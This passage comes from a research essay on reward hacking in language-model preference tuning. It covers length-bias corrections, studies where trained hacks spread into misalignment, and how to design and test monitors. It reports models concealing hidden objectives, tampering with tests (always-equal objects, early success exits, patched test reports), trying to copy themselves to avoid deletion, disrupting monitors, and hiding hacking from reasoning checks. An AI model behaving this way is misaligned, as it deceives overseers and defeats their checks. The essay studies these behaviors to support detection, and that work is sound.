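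An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model has no preference about length but gives higher scores to essays than to trivia answers:

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 20 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Trivia | 120 | 1 | −0.62 |
| Essay | 400 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Essay | 500 | 5 | −0.36 |

Essays are longer, so length and score are strongly correlated across the four answers. Fitting a straight line and subtracting it removes that correlation. But the longer answer to each prompt now scores about one point less than the shorter one, so the calibration has created a bias against longer answers.

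The effects on answer quality were mixed and mostly small. Answers chosen with the calibration had length-controlled win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against answers chosen without it, and were significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where accuracy with AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Huang and colleagues had reported better results in their own tests, in which DPO on calibrated rewards raised length-controlled win rates by roughly 7 to 9.5 points. The retest used the same calibration strength for every reward model, without tuning it.

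A method from *One Bias After Another* did better. It compares a reward model's internal activations on long and short answers to the same prompt, then removes the direction that separates them. This weakened the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate for four, but it fell to 46.2% with AllenAI-Llama-8B. Three of the researchers who ran the retest also developed this method.

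The wider literature has the same gap in evidence. In a survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases, Lamparth and colleagues found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from the retest. Twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained policies were.

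This does not mean that the corrections failed, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, the researchers estimate that Park and colleagues' length correction for DPO significantly lowered the summarization win rate at one setting of β, from about 56% to 45%, but Park's team had called the same drop not statistically significant.

### When the warning sign becomes the target

The length experiment is evidence against monitoring length alone. The policies with the longest answers were the most accurate, and those with the shortest were the least accurate. A developer who treated the growth from 192 to 204 tokens as a warning would have raised a false alarm, and responding with a strong length penalty would have caused the damage the alarm was supposed to prevent.

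Once training penalizes length, a developer has to look for harm in features the penalty does not target, such as stated confidence, hedging, refusals and agreement with the user. Most of these are easy to measure, but the changes may be small. Mean confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so a monitor would need many questions to detect the rise reliably.

The experiment can't show whether confidence would have given an early warning, because the researchers recorded length throughout training but tested accuracy and confidence only after the last step. It also involved only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. A larger model, a weaker length penalty or a reward model that doesn't penalize hedging could produce a different result.

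Correcting several biases at once might prevent some substitution. The method from *One Bias After Another* can remove the directions for length and hedging together. With the hedging direction removed, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers where they could not. This kind of correction did not work well on sycophancy. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* instead included confidence ratings in the reward model's training data, which made policies better calibrated without reducing their performance.

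No one has shown that either approach can prevent the damage from a length penalty. Each added correction also turns another possible warning sign into a training target, so developers who want to keep monitoring a run must leave some features out of the reward.

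## Whether harmless reward hacks lead to serious ones

Harmless habits have so far mattered mainly as symptoms of a faulty reward, but they would matter more if learning one trivial hack made a policy more likely to exploit its reward in other, more harmful ways. Researchers have tested this by teaching models some hacks and then checking for misbehavior they had not taught, and they found that hacking often spread. But most of these models either had information about how their answers would be scored or learned to cheat outright, and neither may be true of a policy that gradually writes longer answers.

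### Habits and aims

Two chatbots could both add chocolate to every recipe for different reasons. One does it out of habit, because training repeatedly rewarded recipes with chocolate. The other aims to do whatever it expects reward models to score highly, and it has learned that they give chocolate high scores. Their recipes would look the same, but if both read that reward models also give high scores to blocks of code, only the second chatbot would start adding them.

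In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) define a model as having an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective in many settings, including settings absent from training. Under this definition, the model does not have to represent the objective internally.

Preference tuning can teach a policy a habit that scores well without teaching it to aim for a high score. Under the exp(r/β) rule, higher-scoring responses become more likely even if the policy has no information about the reward model. Such habits can still spread. In OpenAI's models, for example, mentions of goblins apparently spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. But a habit should spread mostly to similar responses, whereas a policy that aims for a high score would have reason to exploit any flaw it knows about, including ones that lead to harmful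 behavior.

### Fifty-two invented biases

Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model such an aim so that they could check whether other researchers discovered it. They invented 52 reward model biases and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 522,670 documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, about a fictional Oxford study that had found them. Most of the biases are silly. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to any recipe with chocolate in it and to unnecessary decimal places, as in "August has 31.0 days". A few could do harm, such as supposedly lower scores for answers that tell people to see a doctor.

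The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, using supervised fine-tuning followed by 100 steps of reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model. The model read about the other five biases, which included putting color words in Spanish answers and ending legal discussions with advice to call 911, but never practiced exploiting them.

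The table shows how often the model exploited a bias when it had the opportunity.

| Stage | 47 practiced biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The rates before training were above zero because any model sometimes puts chocolate in a recipe. Training the model on documents about the biases barely changed them. Training it to exhibit 47 of the biases then raised the rate for the other five by 25 percentage points, a larger increase than for the 47 themselves. Learned habits alone don't easily explain this, since only the documents' account of reward models connects Spanish color words with chocolate. Five biases are a small sample, but two other choices of held-out biases gave similar results.

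Another test used biases the model had never read about. The researchers gave it several news articles, one reporting a new reward model bias, and asked about a different article. As a control, they sometimes attributed the same preference to another group, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Before the model practiced exploiting biases, it was about equally likely to adopt the preference whether it was attributed to reward models or to another group. Afterward, it was more likely to adopt a preference attributed to reward models.

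When the researchers skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training, the model did much less of this. Practicing dozens of odd behaviors did not produce the same aim without documents explaining why those behaviors earned high scores. This weakens the comparison with ordinary preference tuning, where the policy gets no explanation of the reward model's flaws. But the comparison may still hold for a model trained on recent web text, which probably includes descriptions of length bias and sycophancy.

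Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with the same documents. They used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, pairing high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. This increased exploitation of both practiced and held-out biases. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone generalized worse, although it had worked for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even when a model has read about the biases, whether an aim forms may therefore depend on the model or the details of training.

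### Whether the odd outputs helped auditors

Four teams then investigated the Claude model without knowing how it had been trained. Marks and colleagues had also trained the model to conceal its aim, to make the audits harder. The key discovery in each successful audit was a set of documents about reward model biases, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining data the teams received.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours before the discovery | How odd outputs contributed |
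|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | They didn't |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | They led the team to relevant internal features |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no interpretability tool | 10 | Very little |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No discovery after more than 70 | The team noticed some but could not explain them |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. Team 2 first catalogued the model's strange answers. It then found a feature that became active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a movie, and used related features to find more quirks. When the team gave the model a list of the quirks,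 one of the most active features concerned reward model biases.

Team 3 got the model to reveal information by writing the beginning of its answer. The model then mentioned reward models and the Oxford study, which gave the team search terms. The team had already found the documents through an accidental stylistic artifact. Language models often reuse names for fictional people, so when the team searched for "Carlos Mendoza", a name from one training example, they found a different Carlos Mendoza in a document about the biases.

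Odd outputs could also mislead auditors. The model often added populations and atomic numbers in parentheses because it had learned from its training text that reward models scored them highly, and some auditors spent time looking for coded messages in the numbers. Team 4 could not rule out that the developers had trained each quirk directly. It identified less than 15% of the behaviors and never found their cause.

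An odd output was more useful when the auditor also had access to the model's internals. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the study, gives the example of an omelette recipe that contains chocolate. Searching the training data for similar text finds only other recipes. But the features active while the model writes the recipe include ones about reward model biases, and switching those features on and off shows that they help cause the model to add chocolate.

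These results don't show how well the same methods would work on a model with ordinary stylistic habits, because training data rarely contains an explicit explanation of a model's faults. Four teams of different sizes are also too few to rank the methods. In this model, though, the harmless quirks and the potentially harmful ones shared a cause, so an auditor who investigated the chocolate quirk could have discovered the dangerous preference about doctors.

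### School of Reward Hacks

The Claude model learned an elaborate fictional story about its graders. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*. Their dataset, School of Reward Hacks, has 1,073 short conversations covering 35 kinds of low-stakes task. In each, a user asks for something such as an email or a poem and says how the answer will be scored. The assistant writes a poor answer that scores well, for example by stuffing an email with polite phrases. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, and a GPT-4o-based filter removed harmful or dishonest ones.

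The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on these examples. The models began to hack in new situations, and in five of seven tests they exploited the scoring more than both comparison models did. Some tests only required repeating a phrase, but others let a model choose its own grader or write its own reward function. The trained models tended to choose less knowledgeable graders and write functions that gave the maximum reward.

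Training can make a model more willing to cheat but less able to do so. In one chess test, a model could fake a victory by finding a flaw in the game's code and changing its files. The trained model tried to hack 94% of games, even when the prompt didn't suggest it. But when the prompt explicitly asked for a hack, training reduced the success rate from 27% to 8%. Training on ordinary answers caused a similar drop, so the researchers attribute it to the lack of multi-step tasks in the data.

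GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring. It sometimes described setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband, or tried to copy itself to avoid deletion. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow training leads to broadly harmful behavior. Not all the models showed it. Misaligned answers were also generally less common than after training on insecure code or harmful medical advice, except for attempts to avoid deletion.

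GPT-4.1 developed emergent misalignment when trained on the full mixture of reward hacks, which included badly over-optimized poetry, but not when trained on the coding examples alone. A developer therefore can't assume that exploiting a crude measure of writing style is safer than cheating on a programming test. Mixing in many ordinary conversations did not eliminate the misalignment.

A commenter on the post objected that the examples mostly rewarded the model for including something, so it could have learned to include whatever the scoring criteria mentioned without learning to seek a high score. For example, if a grader awards a point for each mention of the sea in a poem, a model with either tendency will mention it repeatedly. If the grader instead deducts a point for each mention, only a model seeking a high score will leave the sea out.

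The researchers agreed that their data could not separate these possibilities. They had also seen some evidence for the objection. The trained models did less well when the criteria told them to avoid something, and on some questions they were worse than the original model at avoiding a behavior that would lose points. The models had probably learned, at least in part, to repeat what the criteria mentioned. That seems too simple to explain the chess results, where the model had to look for a flaw that nobody had described, but it is a reason not to treat every increase on these tests as evidence of a new aim.

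### From minor harm to serious harm

A model that cheats at poetry might still hold back when cheating would hurt someone. To test this, researchers generated 8,993 tasks in which an AI agent could earn more reward by doing something forbidden. In a minor case, someone might get caught in the rain because of a bad forecast. In a serious one, a drone inspects a warehouse after a fire and earns a point for every hot spot it detects. It can raise its score by starting new fires with a welding torch and then deleting the record.

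Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on about 750 minor-harm tasks, half of which included some oversight, raised its rate of successful hacking on serious-harm tasks with oversight from 28% to 78%. When the training tasks had no oversight, so the model never practiced evading detection, its rate on serious-harm tasks that required evasion still rose from 23% to 50%. GPT-4.1-mini showed a smaller increase in the first case and almost none in the second.

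The tasks were imperfect but probably good enough to support the main result. Human reviewers checked 25 of the hackable tasks and found that 22 worked as intended. On a five-point scale of harm, they rated the minor tasks 2.2 on average and the serious ones 4.1. Only 16 of 25 tasks meant to be impossible to hack worked as intended, which makes it harder to tell whether the model hacked strategically or had started to misbehave regardless of the reward.

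The task format is a bigger problem for applying the result to stylistic habits. Each prompt stated that the model was undergoing reinforcement learning, explained how the reward worked and made clear that the hack was forbidden. The training answers consisted of whatever actions earned the most reward. In effect, the model learned to put a stated score ahead of a stated rule, and the serious tasks tested the same behavior with higher stakes. A policy that writes longer answers during preference tuning usually breaks no rule and is given no description of its reward.

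Models also differ in how far training on some hacks transfers to others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on some ways of exploiting coding tests and then checking whether they used other exploits held out of training. GPT-OSS models used the held-out exploits more often whether or not the prompt asked them to. Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked, which suggests they had become better at hacking but not more inclined to do it.

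### Hacks that models learn by reinforcement

Training data rarely includes examples of deliberate hacks, and in practice a policy more often discovers hacks through reinforcement learning. The o3-mini experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* is closer to this. When trained with a weak grader that missed tampering with tests, the model eventually tried to cheat about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did. The researchers also fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on tests and another on honest attempts.

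| Test | o3-mini: hacking, honest | GPT-4o: hacking, honest |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently answering without a necessary tool | 27.1%, 17.3% | 17.8%, 6.6% |
| Removing safety oversight | 32.8%, 10.4% | 45.7%, 22.9% |
| Inventing facts about events after its training data ends | 65.8%, 63.4% | 8.3%, 4.3% |

Learning to cheat made the four models less trustworthy, but they all scored 0% on the main test of emergent misalignment, so it did not make them openly malicious. In o3-mini, deception and sabotage rose during training with the weak grader and fell with the strict one. A high rate of cheating would therefore have been a good reason to test for deception.

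An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) produced much broader misalignment in the company's real training environments for coding. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, identify the three hacks involved:

- creating an object that claims to equal anything, so every comparison with the correct answer succeeds
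- ending the program with a code for success before the tests run
- changing the testing software's report so that failed tests appear to pass

Each of these hacks makes a wrong program appear correct, unlike a preference for lists or long answers. The models also had help finding them. Some were trained on synthetic documents about the hacks before reinforcement learning, and others had descriptions of them in their prompts during it. Afterward, the models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to be more aligned than they were.

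Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce these results with open models and found that hacking appeared much more consistently than misalignment. The table shows the four runs in which models read documents about the hacks and then learned to use them. The average covers six misalignment tests, including the two shown.

| Model and run | Average misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
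|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

A single test accounts for most of the average in Olmo 7B, and repeating the training with a different random seed changed that test's result by 26 points. A comparison version of Olmo 7B with no opportunity to hack also became slightly more misaligned. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, the documents alone increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to hacking may therefore come from documents about hacking.

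In these experiments, Olmo 32B still hacked under a stronger KL penalty, but its written reasoning unexpectedly included more claims that it was solving the problem properly. Someone who searched the reasoning for mentions of cheating could then conclude that the penalty had worked when it had only made the hacking harder to see.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of coding tasks with exploitable tests and let the models discover the hacks themselves. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. But training produced essentially no change on the same six tests of misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues used.

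The cheating spread to some unfamiliar tasks, mostly ones that resembled the training tasks. On other tasks, the models tried one exploit and gave up, or never looked at the file that would have shown them how to win. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of hacks and a mild tendency to use them, but no general drive to seek reward.

Both models became misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on other data, so they were not immune. Longer or better-tuned reinforcement learning might have produced a different result. Another plausible explanation is the lack of documents about reward hacking. Such documents may teach a model to treat many unrelated tricks as one kind of behavior, perhaps one associated with bad characters, and its first hack could then lead to other bad behavior. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

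### From cheating to longer answers

None of these experiments shows whether rewarding length alone makes a model more likely to deceive people or sabotage oversight. The nearest evidence comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues, who found that a policy trained to exploit a bias toward verbosity also became more sycophantic. That suggests a stylistic hack can lead to some harmful behavior, but flattering users is much closer to ordinary preference tuning than tampering with tests is.

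A habit of writing long answers may transfer less than cheating. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented the broader misalignment with inoculation prompting, which presents the hack as acceptable during training. If the misalignment comes from learning to do something the model recognizes as wrong, learning to add a paragraph to an answer should do little damage. But the evidence is mixed. Yudelson and Ivanov told their models that hacking was terrible, kept rewarding it, and still found no broader misalignment.

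Habits could be harder to distinguish from aims in models that know more about their training. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that older systems usually found hacks by accident, while recent models often reason about how they are being evaluated. Such a model might write a long answer because it expects a grader to like it. The answer would look the same as one written out of habit, so its length would not show why the model wrote it.

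The news-article test from the auditing study could help show whether a stylistic artifact is only a habit or part of a broader responsiveness to what reward models score highly. A developer would show the policy an article claiming that reward models give higher scores to some unrelated feature, such as blocks of code, and a matching article about the tastes of academic reviewers. Running the test before and after preference tuning would show whether the policy had become especially responsive to claims about reward models. If answers doubled in length but the difference between the two articles' effects stayed the same, the length would look like a habit. The test worked on the Claude model even though its training had taught it to hide its aim, because the test measures behavior and doesn't rely on the model's explanation of itself.

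## Building and testing a monitor from surface signals

A monitor for preference tuning would compute a few statistics on the policy's responses at regular intervals and raise an alarm when they changed unusually. None of the experiments described so far tested such a monitor on a mix of sound and damaged training runs, but together they suggest how to build one and what could go wrong in testing it.

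### Setting up the monitor

A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and keep them out of training.
2. Choose a panel of signals, such as length, formatting, word rates, praise and stated confidence.
3. Measure each signal on responses from the starting policy.
4. Save a copy of the policy at regular intervals, have it answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and measure the signals again.
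5. Raise an alarm when a signal has changed by more than a threshold based on earlier sound runs.

The prompts should include several kinds of request, and the results for each should be reported separately. Measuring confidence requires factual questions with known answers, and measuring praise requires prompts in which users share plans or work of varying merit. Borderline cases are also useful because they may elicit more reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* trained models with imperfect rewards to decide whether to answer questions about images. For models of 2 and 4 billion parameters, the rate of reward hacking was 3 to 9 percentage points higher on ambiguous questions than on clear ones.

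The number of questions determines how small a change the monitor can detect. Suppose mean stated confidence rises by 0.04, as it did under the strong length penalty, and the change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 100 questions, the standard error of the average change is 0.025, so a rise of 0.04 could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.008, and the same rise would be unlikely to be chance.

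The share of responses that contain a word is a safer measure than the word's total count, which a few responses can inflate. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), a report by a company that benchmarks AI models, found 316 uses of one swear word in a model's output, but 241 came from two runs that ended in loops. In another run, the model wrote a censored spelling 787 times and the real word five times, so a search for the exact spelling would have missed nearly all of these uses. The panel should also include a comparison of all word frequencies, like the one that found "nuanced".

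Setting the threshold is harder, because a change can be far too large to be chance and still be harmless. In one of the medical runs that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, answers grew by 30% in 75 steps while their benchmark scores improved. The threshold should therefore depend on how much each signal changed in earlier runs that turned out well. Here is an invented example, in which ± gives the standard deviation among sound runs:

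| Signal | Starting policy | Step 200 | Usual change in sound runs | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 240 | 330 | +60 ± 30 | 1.0 |
| Responses with lists | 30% | 52% | +15 ± 10 points | 0.7 |
| Responses that open with praise | 2% | 9% | +1 ± 2 points | 3.0 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 2.0 |

A reader would probably notice the longer answers and extra lists first, but both changed about as much as they do in healthy runs. With a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations, only the change in praise would trigger an alarm. The same threshold should apply to decreases.

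Each added signal or checkpoint is another chance for a false alarm. Five signals at 20 checkpoints make 100 comparisons per run. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, 63% of sound runs would set off at least one. Reducing that share to 20% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per comparison. Real checkpoints resemble their neighbors, so this calculation overstates the share of runs with false alarms. A simpler method is to record the largest excess in each complete sound run and set the threshold so that only a tolerable share of those runs exceed it.

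The developer also has to keep these signals out of the reward, because training that penalizes a signal can make it look normal without fixing the underlying fault.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a developer trains 100 policies and 10 of them exploit the reward model. The monitor flags 8 of those 10, but also 18 of the other 90.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run went wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
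| Run was sound | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

This monitor flags 80% of the bad runs and 20% of the sound ones. Because sound runs are nine times as common, only 8 of its 26 alarms (31%) are correct. The absence of an alarm is fairly reassuring, since only 2 of the 74 unflagged runs (2.7%) were bad.

Such a monitor's value depends on what the developer does after an alarm. Abandoning every flagged run would discard 18 good policies to avoid 8 bad ones. Paying for human ratings of every flagged run makes more sense. Rating those 26 runs would identify 8 bad ones, while rating 26 randomly chosen runs would identify between two and three on average.

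The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often runs go bad. An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds that a run is bad by four, which is the 80% detection rate divided by the 20% false-alarm rate. If one run in ten is bad, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which gives the 31%.

| Share of runs that go wrong | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 63% |
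| 50% | 80% |

In a test with equal numbers of good and bad runs, 80% of the monitor's alarms would be real, but nearly all its alarms would be false in training that rarely fails.

### Swearing by coding agents

Vals AI's data on swearing show the same arithmetic with real failures. In these data, a "run" is one attempt at a task by a finished model, not a training run. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, wrote the strongest swear word in 50 of 2,655 runs on 13 benchmarks. Of the 48 of those runs that had a grade, 46 (96%) failed, compared with about 75% of all graded runs. But 96% of all failures contained no swearing, so an alarm triggered by this word would have missed nearly every failure, even though it would nearly always have been right when it went off.

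The odds of failure were much higher in runs with swearing, at 23:1 compared with about 3:1 overall, although Vals AI concludes that swearing doesn't predict failure. Run length could explain much of the difference. The word appeared in none of the runs under 100 steps but in 29 of the 370 runs of at least 500 steps, and agents are often struggling in long runs. A fair test would compare runs of similar length on the same benchmark. The warning also tended to come late, as 95 of the 112 replies with the word were in the second half of a run.

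A follow-up, Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026), searched 200,353 runs by 102 models. Fourteen models swore, all released on or after July 16, 2026. Excluding Inkling 2 Small, models used the strongest word in 33 graded runs, and 29 of those failed. The word never appeared in a message in those runs, so a monitor would have needed access to the models' reasoning to detect it. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that 12% of runs with profanity succeeded, compared with 39% of all runs.

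A monitor that flags swearing needs a separate baseline for each model, because models swore at very different rates. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 133 of its 198 runs on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Flagging two-thirds of runs does little to help a developer find the ones that need attention. The same monitor would have been useless for the 88 models that never swore.

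Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals AI reports, told The Economist that models swear when they are stuck. He tentatively suggests, according to TechSpot, that developers now train models on harder tasks, where the models reach more dead ends and repeat the frustrated language of their pretraining data. If so, swearing is a sign of difficulty, not of a faulty reward.

Training can also change the rate without any known loss of quality. Ember-1 is a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that the company Fireworks trained to match K3's performance with about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. It swore in 1.8% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for K3. A monitor comparing the two would probably have raised an alarm, but the increase alone isn't evidence that Ember-1 is worse at its tasks.

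### Testing the monitor on training runs

Testing a monitor requires past training runs, including some that went wrong, with true quality measured independently of the reward at every checkpoint. The measure could be human ratings, questions with known answers, or a reward model or judge kept out of training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* used a 235-billion-parameter judge, because people could not have rated thousands of samples from hundreds of checkpoints. In one run, the training reward rose steadily while the judge's rating fell by about one point out of ten. The judge classified 42.6% of the trained model's outputs as reward hacks.

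A judge can share the reward model's biases, as GPT-4 did when it preferred answers that people found wordy and incomplete. The developer should therefore have people rate a sample of the same responses, including some from late in training, where the judge is most likely to be wrong.

The developer should set the monitor's thresholds using runs with some reward models and test them on runs with others. Runs that share a reward model also share its flaws, so if the same reward model appeared in both groups, the test could not show whether the monitor worked on unfamiliar flaws.

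The test also needs many bad runs. If a monitor catches 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate extends from 44% to 97%. Collecting enough runs takes a lot of compute, even with small models. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, using about 9,000 GPU-hours, or 28 per run. They plan to release the responses from every step, which would let others check whether length or formatting changed before hacking became common. Results from coding might not apply to preference tuning, though.

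Noise makes lead time hard to measure, because it obscures when quality began to fall. Here is an invented run with an alarm threshold of 2.5:

| Step | Largest excess, in standard deviations | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 58% |
| 150 | 1.9 | 61% |
| 200 | 2.7 | 63% |
| 250 | 3.4 | 64% |
| 300 | 4.0 | 61% |
| 350 | 4.6 | 55% |

The alarm goes off at step 200. The lead time is 50 steps if measured to the win rate's peak at step 250, or 150 steps if measured to its first clear fall at step 350. The smaller drop at step 300 could be chance, because if each win rate comes from 400 comparisons, its standard error is about 2.5 points. A researcher should choose one of these definitions before looking at the results. The lead time is also uncertain because checkpoints are 50 steps apart, so the signal could have crossed the threshold at any point after step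 150.

A monitor that went off at step 10 of every run would have a long lead time but couldn't distinguish bad runs from good ones. Researchers should therefore compare the panel with rules that ignore style, such as stopping every run at the same step or at a fixed KL divergence. The panel is worth adding only if it finds more of the bad runs than these rules do at the same false-alarm rate.

### Rival detectors

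Researchers have developed more elaborate methods to detect or predict reward hacking. The table lists what three of these methods require and what the researchers compared each one with.

| Detector | When it can give a warning | What it requires | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers inside a reward model | At each checkpoint | A specially trained reward model | Other measures of distance |
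| Sampling of rare exploits | At each checkpoint | Known exploits and a fine-tuned copy of the model | Other ways of prompting exploits, and the probability of sample exploits |
| SimHack | Before training | About ten small training runs and a reliable way to label hacks | Five real runs of each planned one |

None of these comparisons included response length or formatting, so they can't show whether the extra effort produces a better warning than a word count would.

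**Outliers inside a reward model.** MOP, which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* used for early stopping, measures how many of the policy's responses are unlike those of the starting policy. It depends on a reward model that condenses each response into a short list of numbers, trained to keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. If s is the list for a new response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the lists for the starting policy's responses, the squared distance is

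D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

For a list with only one number, D is how many standard deviations the response is from the mean. The matrix Σ extends this to several correlated numbers. A response is an outlier if the starting policy would produce a response at least that far from the mean less than 1% of the time. MOP is the share of responses that are outliers, so it should start near 1%. If 150 of 1,000 responses are outliers later in training, MOP is 15%.

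Across four models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacks were consistently outliers. MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs with an ordinary reward model. Each check takes little compute because it requires only a set of responses and one pass through the reward model. But a developer who already has an ordinary reward model would need to train a different kind, because outliers in the ordinary one were not a reliable sign of hacking.

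MOP may partly measure length indirectly. GPT-4's instructions listed verbose or repetitive text as one form of reward hacking, along with excessive caution and off-target answers. The paper plots response length during training, but does so to show that its reward model reduces length bias. With little extra work, this kind of experiment could also compare how early length and MOP each rose before the win rate fell.

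**Sampling rare exploits.** EleutherAI tried to detect a model's tendency to cheat on coding tests before cheating was common enough to observe. Researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on examples of cheating that contained no reasoning. They had this copy reason about coding problems, took the first few words of its reasoning, and had the original model continue from them. They weighted each exploit by how likely the original model was to begin that way on its own. If the original model would write a certain opening once in 100,000 responses, and half of the continuations cheat, that opening contributes five exploits per million responses.

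The estimates were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated three exploits per billion responses, while direct sampling found about 290,000 per billion. The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI used it to predict which of 16 kinds of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of responses, as six did. With only the first few checkpoints, the trend ranked a kind that passed 10% above one that didn't in 54 of the 60 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.90. With slightly more data, the AUROC was 1.00.

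EleutherAI acknowledges that this test was easier than real monitoring. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach one model to cheat, and most of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data. A developer would also need examples of the exploits in advance, so the method could miss a new kind of exploit.

The researchers also searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for a simple surface signal, words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such words. Later, when cheating was common, 16.7% of 192 exploits had none. An alarm based on these words would have missed most of the early exploits, which looked accidental.

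**SimHack.** Before a run starts, Deng and colleagues predict the onset of hacking, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the policy's responses are hacks. In one of their two settings, the policy could get full reward by writing its own testing function, which the grader would run. In the other, it could write code that worked only on the examples in the prompt.

The simulator assigns three probabilities to each training prompt: that the policy answers correctly, hacks, or does something else. At each simulated step, it samples outcomes for some of the prompts and updates the probabilities. The update rules come from real runs and include how rewarding a hack on one prompt affects others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

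The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight training plans for the 4-billion-parameter model. Its median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimating each plan's onset from five real runs of that plan was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, because runs of the same plan varied so much. A policy's hacking rate before training was not enough to predict the onset.

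SimHack also helped the researchers find better ways to order the training prompts. With the orders they selected, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the policies wrote slightly more correct code before then. Putting easy problems first was one of the choices that made hacking start sooner.

SimHack depends most on a reliable way to label whether each response is a hack, which preference tuning lacks. Coding problems have hidden tests, but no equivalent test can determine whether an answer flatters the user too much. An onset of 50% is also very late for a warning, since nearly half of the responses could already be hacks.

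### Whether tracking habits is endless patching

One objection to the panel is that policies can always develop habits it doesn't include. In their survey, Wang and colleagues compare this kind of tracking to whack-a-mole. They argue that ad hoc patches are insufficient because individual hacks are instances of a general strategy, in which a policy learns to satisfy the evaluator wherever that is easier than doing the task. Correcting one of the evaluator's preferences may therefore only lead the policy to exploit another, as in bias substitution.

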